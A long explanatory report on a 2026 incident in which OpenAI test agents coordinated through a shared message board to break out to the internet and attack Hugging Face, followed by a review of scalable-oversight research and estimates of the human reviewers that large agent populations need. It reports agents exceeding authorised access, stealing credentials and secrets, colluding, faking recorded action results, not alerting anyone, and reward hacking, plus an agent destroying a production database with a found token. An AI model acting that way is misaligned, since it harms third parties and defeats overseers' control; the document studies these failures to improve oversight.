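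In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board or didn't grasp its significance. Staff fixed the flaw the agents had used, but the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight by another route.

OpenAI recognized the attack partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, more than eight days after the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack,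 since its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's server.

Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created a new administrator account.

### How separate tasks became a joint project

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that couldn't solve its task but had plenty of budget left kept trying other things, and eventually examined the shared server, where it could see traces of other agents. On 8 July, one agent left a note there asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages.

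OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them had used the board by 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents soon divided up the work. One with a large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task, then assigned jobs to other agents, which passed on parts of those jobs. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. But agents sometimes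 overwrote each other's work, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

Most of the agents were copies of the same model, which probably helped them communicate. METR noticed that agents often understood messages too terse to make sense on their own, perhaps because the sender and recipient were the same model working on similar tasks. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate through an approved tool, and believes that this carried over to improvised channels. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs used to produce the model.

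The attack spread through the board in the same way. One agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and later found a flaw that exposed internal files. When a second agent confirmed the flaw, hundreds stopped what they were doing. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to administering several groups of machines. They also downloaded private data and four private code repositories.

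### What the agents were looking for

METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Most of them no longer needed answers, because the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the board. But in their reasoning (the text a model generates before it acts), they assumed that the scoring program would also read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Early accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets.

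The program did no such check. As METR understands it, the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags.

METR's evidence about the agents' motives is tentative. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, labeling about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scoring and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's report, which METR didn't see before publication, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would have left the main motive in place, but removing the impossible tasks would have addressed both motives.

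### Why checking agents one at a time could miss it

Some agents' records would have looked fairly innocent on their own. For example, one agent stored stolen material in a public dataset, and another read it there without ever connecting to the machines it came from. A reviewer with only the second agent's record might have seen an ordinary visit to a public website, since the theft is obvious only when both records are read together.

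Many other records were incriminating by themselves. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A monitor that read each agent's reasoning separately would therefore have had plenty to flag. If it had only a 1% chance of flagging each of the 700 attackers, and these chances were independent, it would have flagged about seven, and the chance of flagging none would have been below 0.1%.

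But a reviewer could have dismissed all seven as agents cheating on a hacking test, much as the responders did in June. She could have recognised an organised attack only by comparing the cases and noticing that they led to the same message board. Checking agents individually could therefore have revealed the misbehaviour but not its scale.

No agent raised the alarm. METR used AI to search about 1,300 records for agents that considered telling a person. It found between three and six, and none of them told anyone. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. A few agents showed restraint. One refused to join because the activity looked malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. These objections stayed in the agents' own records or on the message board, where no person was reading them.

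### Using AI to read the records

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each record were only one million tokens long, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 38 working years to finish. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

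The analysis contained errors, some of which the investigators didn't catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when one attacker submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies, but because some of the attackers ran on the same model, it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled the investigators.

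The best check of whether the records were complete was a random sample of messages. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so records by searching for signs of the break-in. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and could match only three of those 15 to agents in the records. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set. From a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators' AI traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author or to a gap in an agent's record. Only one could not be traced at all, which gives about 95% confidence that agents missing from the set wrote fewer than 5% of the messages.

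This check shows that the records were nearly complete, but not that the AI understood them. The figure of 1,200 agents comes from a simple text search and is fairly reliable. The figure of 700 attackers depends on an AI model's judgement of what each agent was doing, and claims about motive depend on that judgement even more. METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones whose records people can read themselves. It adds that, without AI, it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

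The records weren't fully reliable either, because in at least 96 of them (about 7%) agents had faked the recorded result of an action. The fakes METR found were all small, obvious tests, but an earlier search by an AI had missed them, and a more skilful fake would be harder to spot.

OpenAI also set the dates and could redact non-public information, although METR says it disclosed any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI was taking full credit for an independent investigation conducted under very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't agree to it.

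### AI monitors or conventional logs

There are two views of which tools should have caught the attack. One is that conventional security tools and logs provided warnings, and the main problem was what people did with them. These tools and logs registered the port scan in June, the failing server in July and the unusual account activity on 19 July. Matching credentials, a server name and a storage account then connected the two companies' investigations. None of this required an AI to read an agent's reasoning. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) attributes the warning signs OpenAI missed to gaps in monitoring and governance.

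OpenAI puts more weight on AI monitors that read agents' reasoning. It already used them, mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff and less on research tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Such a monitor can detect that an agent described contacting Hugging Face as out of bounds in its reasoning, while a network log can show only that the agent made contact.

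OpenAI's claim is plausible, but the company expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for. The report also gives no false alarm rate. An earlier alert helps only if somebody acts on it. The responders in June already knew about the message board, and a monitor's report might have led them to the same decision.

This was also an easy case for a monitor that reads reasoning, because the agents were open about what they were doing. METR found a lot of reasoning about getting past automated checks but only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last such warning. If future agents reveal less in their reasoning, conventional logs will matter more, provided the agents can't alter them. It makes sense to keep both the reasoning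 and the conventional logs, and to have the same people review them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym and stopped all use of the research model. It has been tightening the isolation of its research systems from the internet, with two separate layers of network isolation around risky work. It extended its reasoning monitors to the training and testing of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

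The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June the test continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop, whereas under the new rule somebody has to justify letting it continue. The rule will be hard to follow if false alarms are common, since each could take up to half an hour to clear and staff would be under pressure to go faster.

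The evidence that these changes work comes from OpenAI's own tests, most of them preliminary. OpenAI ran an existing review system, which checks risky actions by its coding agents, on some records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's systems.

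Replaying an old attack also can't show whether the new defences would stop agents that find a different route, as these agents did about two days after the July repairs. METR did not assess the fixes. In August OpenAI was still building a system to shut tests down when nobody answers an alert.

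## An experiment on weaker AI systems overseeing stronger ones

METR's investigators needed GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the Hugging Face attack, although some of the attackers ran on the same model. Human supervisors will depend on help from AI more often as agents become more capable than people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) used games to estimate how often one AI system could successfully oversee a more capable one. For the same gap in capability, the estimates ranged from 9.4% to 51.7%, depending on the game.

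### A chain of overseers

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two earlier definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as the problem of supervising systems that might outperform people at most relevant skills. Anyone supervising a "country of geniuses" would face both problems, because they would have too little time and too little ability.

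In one proposed solution, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, people use a model they already trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that works, they trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next. OpenAI's 2023 "superalignment" plan similarly relied on a roughly human-level AI researcher to help oversee more capable systems.

In a chain, no overseer has to supervise a system far beyond its own ability, but every step has to work. If a chain has four steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With ten such steps, it would succeed about 60% of the time.

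### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues treated each step as a game between an overseer and an overseen system, and measured skill with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If the overseer has a rating of *G* and the overseen system a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. If the ratings are equal, each side wins half the time. If the overseen system is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

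The researchers tested 14 language models between February and April 2025. In each game, the models played many rounds against each other, both as overseer and as overseen system. A program then found the ratings that best fitted the results, giving each model a separate rating for each role. The last column of the table gives the estimates from the paper's final version for a chain that starts with an overseer 400 points below the system it must ultimately control. The 400-point gap is in general capability, which the researchers measured separately from skill in the games.

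| Game | Overseer | Overseen system | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players who must find the opponent hidden among them | The hidden opponent, who removes the others one by one | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge who reads three rounds of argument | Two models that argue for opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer who must say whether a program contains a deliberate hidden fault | A model that tries to add one | 10.0% |
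| Wargames | A monitor that tries to contain an AI at a fictional company | The AI, which has instructions to escape | 9.4% |

The 51.7% figure for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed in a single debate would be right half the time. In the other three games, a player acting at random almost never wins. Debate's much higher figure therefore doesn't show that it is five times as effective as code review.

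### From general capability to skill in each role

Engels and colleagues measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected skill in a game to vary with this rating in up to three stages. Models too weak to play at all would do equally badly. Above some minimum, skill would rise in a straight line with general capability, until a model played as well as possible and further capability didn't help.

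The researchers checked this on a counting game. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first player can always win by leaving a multiple of five after each turn, which means taking one token first. The weakest models couldn't play properly, the strongest had no room to improve, and among the models in between, skill rose with capability. For the oversight games, a statistical test that penalised more complicated curves chose how many of these three parts the data justified.

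Oversight depends on whether the overseer or the overseen system gains more from extra capability. In Mafia and Wargames, both improved, but overseers improved faster. In Debate, more capable judges were better at finding the right answer, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, overseers started with an advantage, but the overseen systems' skill rose faster, so the overseen systems would overtake the overseers among sufficiently capable models. The overseen systems improved because they more often produced a fault that worked. Working faults from the more capable models were no harder to detect.

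The estimates differ partly because of these slopes and partly because of how large an advantage either role has at the start. Wargames had the lowest estimate even though its overseers improved faster, because faster improvement can take a long time to make up for an initial disadvantage.

The 400-point estimates are also extrapolations. The 14 models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart, and the calculation assumes that the straight lines continue beyond the models tested. The true success rates would be higher if skill at escaping levelled off before skill at oversight, and lower if oversight levelled off first. According to the researchers' summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls to almost zero at gaps of around 1,000 points. In the final paper, Debate is an exception, levelling off near 50%.

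### Finding the best number of steps

More steps make the gap at each step smaller, but they also add more chances to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the chain's success for different numbers of steps and chose the best. If both roles gain one point of skill for each point of general capability, the chance that a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds is

P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − C + C/n)/400))^(−n)

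where *C* is the gap in general capability between the first overseer and the final system, and *D* is the gap between their skills in the game. The difference *C* − *D* is the advantage that an overseer has over an equally capable opponent. The table uses the formula for a capability gap of 400 points and two assumed advantages.

| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | Overseer has no advantage |
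|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 1.7% |

When the task favours the overseer, two steps are better than one. With two steps, each overseer supervises a system only 200 points more capable than itself and wins 76% of the time, so both win about 58% of the time. A third step makes each game easier, but not by enough to make up for having to win three games. When the task gives the overseer no advantage, even a slightly stronger opponent wins more than half the time, so every extra step lowers the chance that oversight succeeds.

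A chain can therefore help considerably if overseeing is easier than evading oversight, but not if it is harder. Even in games that hugely favour the overseer, the best number of steps is limited, at about nine for a capability gap of 1,500 points. In three of the four oversight games, the best number rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for some gaps, but one was best for larger gaps because the overseers had lost their early advantage.

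Developers would also have to repeat the process as they build new models. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure meant a permanent loss of control, the chance of staying in control would fall exponentially with each new model. If each new system required another four-step chain with an 81% chance of success, the chance that every chain worked would be 54% after three systems and 44% after four.

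### Why shared errors matter

The 81% figure assumes that the four steps fail independently. If the overseers tend to fail in the same situations, the chain can succeed more often than that, up to 95% of the time if all four always fail together.

Shared errors do much more harm when a developer relies on extra overseers to catch what the first one misses. If two overseers check each step and each misses 5% of the problems, a four-step chain succeeds 99% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 81% of the time when both miss the same problems.

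AI judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A person would probably have trusted the panel most on those items, because it was unanimous.

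Choosing models from different companies may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, while *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found about as much correlation between providers as within them. The first result came from multiple-choice questions and the second from judgements about which response was better, so both may be right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. This is more worrying for a chain, because second opinions would then be least useful at the top, where people are least able to check the work themselves.

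Each step in a chain also depends on the previous one, because if an overseer wrongly approves a flawed model, that model becomes the next overseer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the unverified alignment of overseer AIs a core research gap and says researchers still need to quantify how reliable nested oversight is.

### From games to supervising a population

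The experiment ran only single games, and the results for a complete chain are calculations of what would happen if several games followed one another. The models that acted as adversaries were instructed to do so, and a system that had learned harmful aims in training might behave differently. Chatbot Arena measures whether people like a model's answers, which is an imperfect guide to how well it would run a laboratory or attack a server.

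Skill in these games may not predict skill at supervision. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseer knows that somebody is working against it. A monitor at a company looks through mostly harmless work, so it also needs a very low false alarm rate. The 9.4% success rate in Wargames is how often the overseer contained one determined opponent through an entire simulated campaign, with another AI model deciding who won. It doesn't mean that a company's monitor would catch 9.4% of harmful actions.

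Supervising a population is also quite different from one overseer facing one system. Mafia has five overseers for a single opponent, but a company with many agents would have more agents than overseers. The two debaters are rivals, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries and divided up the work. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of actions and messages grows with the number of agents, and that a reviewer also has to follow interactions spread across all of them. A ratio of wins to losses in a two-sided game doesn't measure whether an overseer can follow those interactions.

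Engels and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call their settings simplified and say that dependence between real steps could make errors either worse or better. They relied on prompts to produce deceptive behaviour because many of the models were proprietary and outsiders couldn't retrain them to be adversarial. Their main defence is that the method can be used beyond these particular games. A developer could measure both roles in a realistic test, plot the two lines, and calculate the best chain from them. They consider such tests the most important next step. This is a fair defence of the method, but the four percentages are still results about old models playing games, and they are little evidence of the failure rate of any real supervision system.

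### Later experiments on debate

Researchers have since tested debate on harder tasks and with more capable models. The Debate game is based on an earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). That study tested judges on finished debates but didn't use their verdicts to train the debaters, and such training is a major reason for studying debate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate in training. A Google model solved mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. When trained with this judge alone, the stronger model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The critic received a higher reward when the judge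 rejected the solution, and the solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted it.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. This is more useful because outside mathematics a developer usually has no answer key for deciding when to stop training. Weakening the judge further made reward hacking start sooner, but an extra round of debate compensated for this.

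The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. The limit stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. The gap was also modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about an overseer that can solve almost none.

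Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, included a wider gap in ability between the models. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged. Adding a critic helped three pairs and made no measurable difference to the other two. In one of the pairs that improved, the stronger model solved 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge only 12.5%.

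A wide gap in problem-solving therefore doesn't rule out useful supervision. Success seemed to depend on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The experiment covered only five pairs, so this is still a hypothesis, as the researchers say. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge needs a minimum level of capability. Both experiments used tasks whose answers a computer can check, and supervision is hardest where no such check exists.

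### People and AI systems as judges

A chain of oversight starts with people, so it matters whether debate helps them too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

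This supports debate, but judges who are wrong more than 40% of the time are a poor basis for approving a powerful system. Groups did somewhat better. When the researchers combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

Results for AI judges were mixed. When the models were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models were more accurate before the debate than the people were after it, so they had less room to improve. The paper's title is a little too sweeping, because debate helped some of the AI judges.

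Adding AI judges did not solve the problem of shared errors. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The fall came mainly from panels in which two of the three judges had been instructed to hold the true belief. The accuracy of those panels dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A developer who wants several AI overseers should therefore probably have different models judge independently before any discussion.

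### AI-assisted review in practice

AI review of AI work is already common in software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a model that reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. Over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive, which is evidence that they find the reviews useful. This figure doesn't measure the share of faults the model catches, because developers can't react to a fault that neither they nor the reviewer noticed. The same Codex model writes and reviews code, which makes shared blind spots more likely. The reviewer did much better when it could read the whole code repository than when it saw only the changes, so giving an overseer more information may help as much as making it more capable.

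Work on supervising several agents at once is at an earlier stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, warns in *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* that methods for single agents may not scale to large populations. It would like to fund work on extending scalable oversight to groups of agents, and on tools for detecting collusion and tracing a failure to the agents that caused it. Its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* also covers methods for monitoring populations of agents already in use.

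Human capacity for oversight has received even less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production. Its authors also knew of no research on how to scale human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

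## How many people a million agents would need, and proposals to change the number

Even a long chain of AI overseers leaves some cases for people to decide. A simple formula gives the number of people this takes:

reviewers = agents × cases per agent per week × hours per case ÷ review hours per reviewer per week

A case is anything a person has to judge, such as an approval request or a flagged transcript. The estimates below assume that each reviewer spends 30 hours a week on cases and the rest of the working week on training, meetings and breaks.

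### Estimates from Anthropic's figures

In August 2026, people at Anthropic received about 50 cases a week from a platform with about 30,000 agents, or one for every 600 agents. If each case takes an hour, two reviewers can handle them all. At the same rate, a million agents would need 56 reviewers, and the 50 million in Amodei's thought experiment would need about 2,800.

These reviewers would see only what several automated filters had let through. If people instead checked every flag from the offline monitor, a million agents would need about 18,500 reviewers and 50 million would need 926,000, assuming ten minutes per flag and 100,000 flags a week at Anthropic now. Anthropic hasn't published its weekly number of flags, and 100,000 is a high guess that fits its published flag rate only if transcripts are very short.

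| What people review | Weekly volume for 30,000 agents | Assumed time each | Reviewers for 1 million agents | Reviewers for 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases | 50 | 1 hour | 56 | 2,800 |
| Actions the online monitor blocked | 4,800 | 5 minutes | 440 | 22,000 |
| All offline flags | 100,000 (assumed) | 10 minutes | 18,500 | 926,000 |
| Every decision | 226 million | 10 seconds | 700,000 | 35 million |

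Reviewing every flag instead of only the escalated cases takes over 300 times as many people. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much a company trusts its filters, and much less on how quickly its reviewers work.

### Why the number may not grow in proportion

The table assumes that 33 times as many agents produce 33 times as many cases. One reason to doubt this is that the 50 weekly cases may reflect how many cases Anthropic's staff can read, not how many deserve reading. If so, we would learn little about the amount of risk by scaling up that number.

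Interactions between agents could also grow faster than the population. There are about 450 million possible pairs among 30,000 agents and about 500 billion among a million, over 1,100 times as many. If each agent works with only ten others, the number of connections grows only in proportion to the population. But if all the agents use the same server, any agent might affect any other.

Cases may take much longer than an hour on average. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face attack, or about 144 hours of work, even with AI doing most of the reading. If one case in 100 took that long and the rest took an hour, the average would be 2.4 hours and a million agents would need 135 reviewers instead of 56.

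Cases may also arrive in bursts, because copies of a model share its flaws. If a faulty update caused 1% of a million agents to misbehave in one afternoon, 56 reviewers would need six weeks to review the 10,000 cases. However, one explanation might settle them all if somebody recognises that they have the same cause.

Agents also work at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 5.6 people. A staff of 56 would keep ten on duty at a time to watch a million agents.

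Hiring also has to keep up with growth. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from a similar constraint, that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If the workload grows by a constant percentage each year while the staff grows by a constant number of people, the workload eventually exceeds what they can handle, however many reviewers there were at the start. If there is no other hiring, multiplying the staff by *k* postpones this by

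ln(k) / ln(1 + g)

years, where *g* is the yearly growth rate of the workload. At 30% growth, doubling the staff buys 2.6 years. If the workload instead grew fivefold a year, about as fast as the computing used to train leading models, doubling the staff would buy only five months. Halving the time per case with better tools would buy the same five months.

### Oversight saturation

In terms of the formula, what Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation begins when the cases need more hours of review than the reviewers have. Suppose a company has 56 reviewers for a million agents and then doubles the number of agents without hiring more reviewers. Either half the cases wait, or reviewers spend 30 minutes on each case instead of an hour. The second outcome is harder to notice because there is no backlog and the company's records show that people reviewed every case.

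Patent offices provide some of the best evidence of how having less time affects review. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they could spend on each application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Examining patents differs from supervising agents, but this evidence comes from real decisions rather than reviewers' own accounts.

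Reid and colleagues recommend tracking the age of the oldest waiting request and how often reviewers overrule an agent. They also propose a more direct test, in which experts study a set of old cases with as much time as they need, and reviewers then judge the same cases at their usual pace. If the experts find problems in 40 cases and the reviewers catch 28 of them, the reviewers are missing 30% of the known problems. The test can't measure problems that the experts also missed.

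### Why few reviewers need not mean safety

A company can reduce its need for reviewers by making its monitors less sensitive. Suppose agents take a billion actions, roughly as many as Anthropic's 30,000 agents took in August, and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful actions flags 900 and misses 100. If it also flags one in 50,000 harmless actions, that adds about 20,000 false alarms, so people have about 20,900 flags to check.

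The table compares this monitor with two others. All the rates are invented, and the last column assumes that reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag and have a month to check them all.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions missed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 in 50,000 | 900 | 20,000 | 100 | 26 |
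| 99% | 1 in 5,000 | 990 | 200,000 | 10 | 250 |

The worst monitor requires the fewest reviewers, so a company that reported only its number of reviewers or escalations would appear to have the fewest problems if it used that monitor.

Reviewers may also fail to recognise the harm in a flagged action. With the 90% monitor, they see about 22 harmless actions for every harmful one, which makes careful checking hard to sustain. If they wrongly clear a fifth of the harmful actions they see, another 180 get through, for a total of 280. With a million agents behaving the same way, the total would be about 9,300 a month.

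### How many checks would show that failures are rare

A company might instead show that its agents almost never do harm by checking a random sample of their actions. If a fraction *p* of actions are harmful, the chance that *n* independent checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance has to be 5% or less, which requires about 3/*p* checks. Showing that fewer than one action in a million is harmful therefore takes about three million checks that find no harm. At ten minutes each, these checks would occupy 320 reviewers for a year. A single harmful action in the sample would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million checks.

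Even with this result, agents could take almost 1,000 harmful actions a month at a volume of a billion actions a month, because the rate of harmful actions could be just under one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, which they aren't if the copies share flaws. Suppose the three million actions come from 30,000 tasks of 100 actions each, and failures within a task have a correlation of 0.1. The sample then provides only as much evidence as about 275,000 independent checks, enough to show that the failure rate is below roughly one in 92,000. This correlation is illustrative, and some shared flaws would weaken the evidence far more. If every copy fails on a particular date, or when a particular piece of software is missing, any number of checks could pass before that happens. A new version of the model may also behave differently, so the company can't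 simply apply the old version's results to it.

### Fewer requests and narrower permissions

If each agent asks for approval ten times a week and each request takes two minutes to review, a million agents would need about 11,100 reviewers. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules decide low-risk, reversible requests and sending people those that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain. If people review 5% of requests and spend ten minutes on each, about 2,800 reviewers would be needed, a quarter as many, even though each review takes five times as long. The risk is that the rules classify a dangerous request as routine and no person reviews it.

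Dropping unclear requests for approval may reduce supervision only slightly. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee describes approving commands from Claude Code. He often didn't understand what the agent wanted to do or why, and eventually gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He found it more useful that the agent could access only the files in its working folder.

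Narrow permissions reduce the harm an agent can do when nobody is checking. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion destroyed the company's live database and its backups, and the founder was still restoring service 30 hours later. The attempt would have failed if the agent had been unable to read that file or if the token hadn't allowed deletion.

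Lee argues that agents are easier to restrict than people. An employee does many jobs and needs access for all of them, but a company can start a separate copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires. The argument is strong for routine work. But someone still has to define the limits for each kind of task, and limits that are too tight lead to more access requests, which partly cancels the saving in reviewers.

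### Identities and records of delegation

Good records mainly reduce the time a reviewer spends on each case. When 20 agents share one account, a log shows what the account did but not which agent did it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every instance its own identity, linking it to a named person, and recording each message and handoff between agents. If a reviewer spends 40 minutes of an hour-long case working out which agent did what, and better records cut this to 10 minutes, the case takes half an hour and a million agents need 28 reviewers instead of 56.

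Records can also stop some abuses of delegation. Suppose one agent is allowed to read a company's payroll but not change it. It asks a second agent, which is allowed to change the payroll, to replace an employee's bank details, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The company can prevent it by checking again, before every sensitive action, that a person with the right authority wanted it done.

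Records are of limited use when harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, because there is no decisive step to find. They are also limited when agents act under somebody else's identity, as they did at Hugging Face with users' credentials.

A technical identity also does not establish who is legally responsible for an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not whose legal authority it was using. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a responsible person or company, with software that checks the relevant legal rules when the agent acts. This could help when agents from several companies work together, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the design in practice and that some agents would remain outside it.

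### Limits on the number of agents

Running fewer agents is the most direct way to reduce the number of reviewers needed. Davenport (2026), in *It’s the Agents, Stupid!*, wants to outlaw large swarms. He thinks people can keep track of only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that even a team of people couldn't follow a larger group. If each person supervised nine agents, a million agents would need about 111,000 people.

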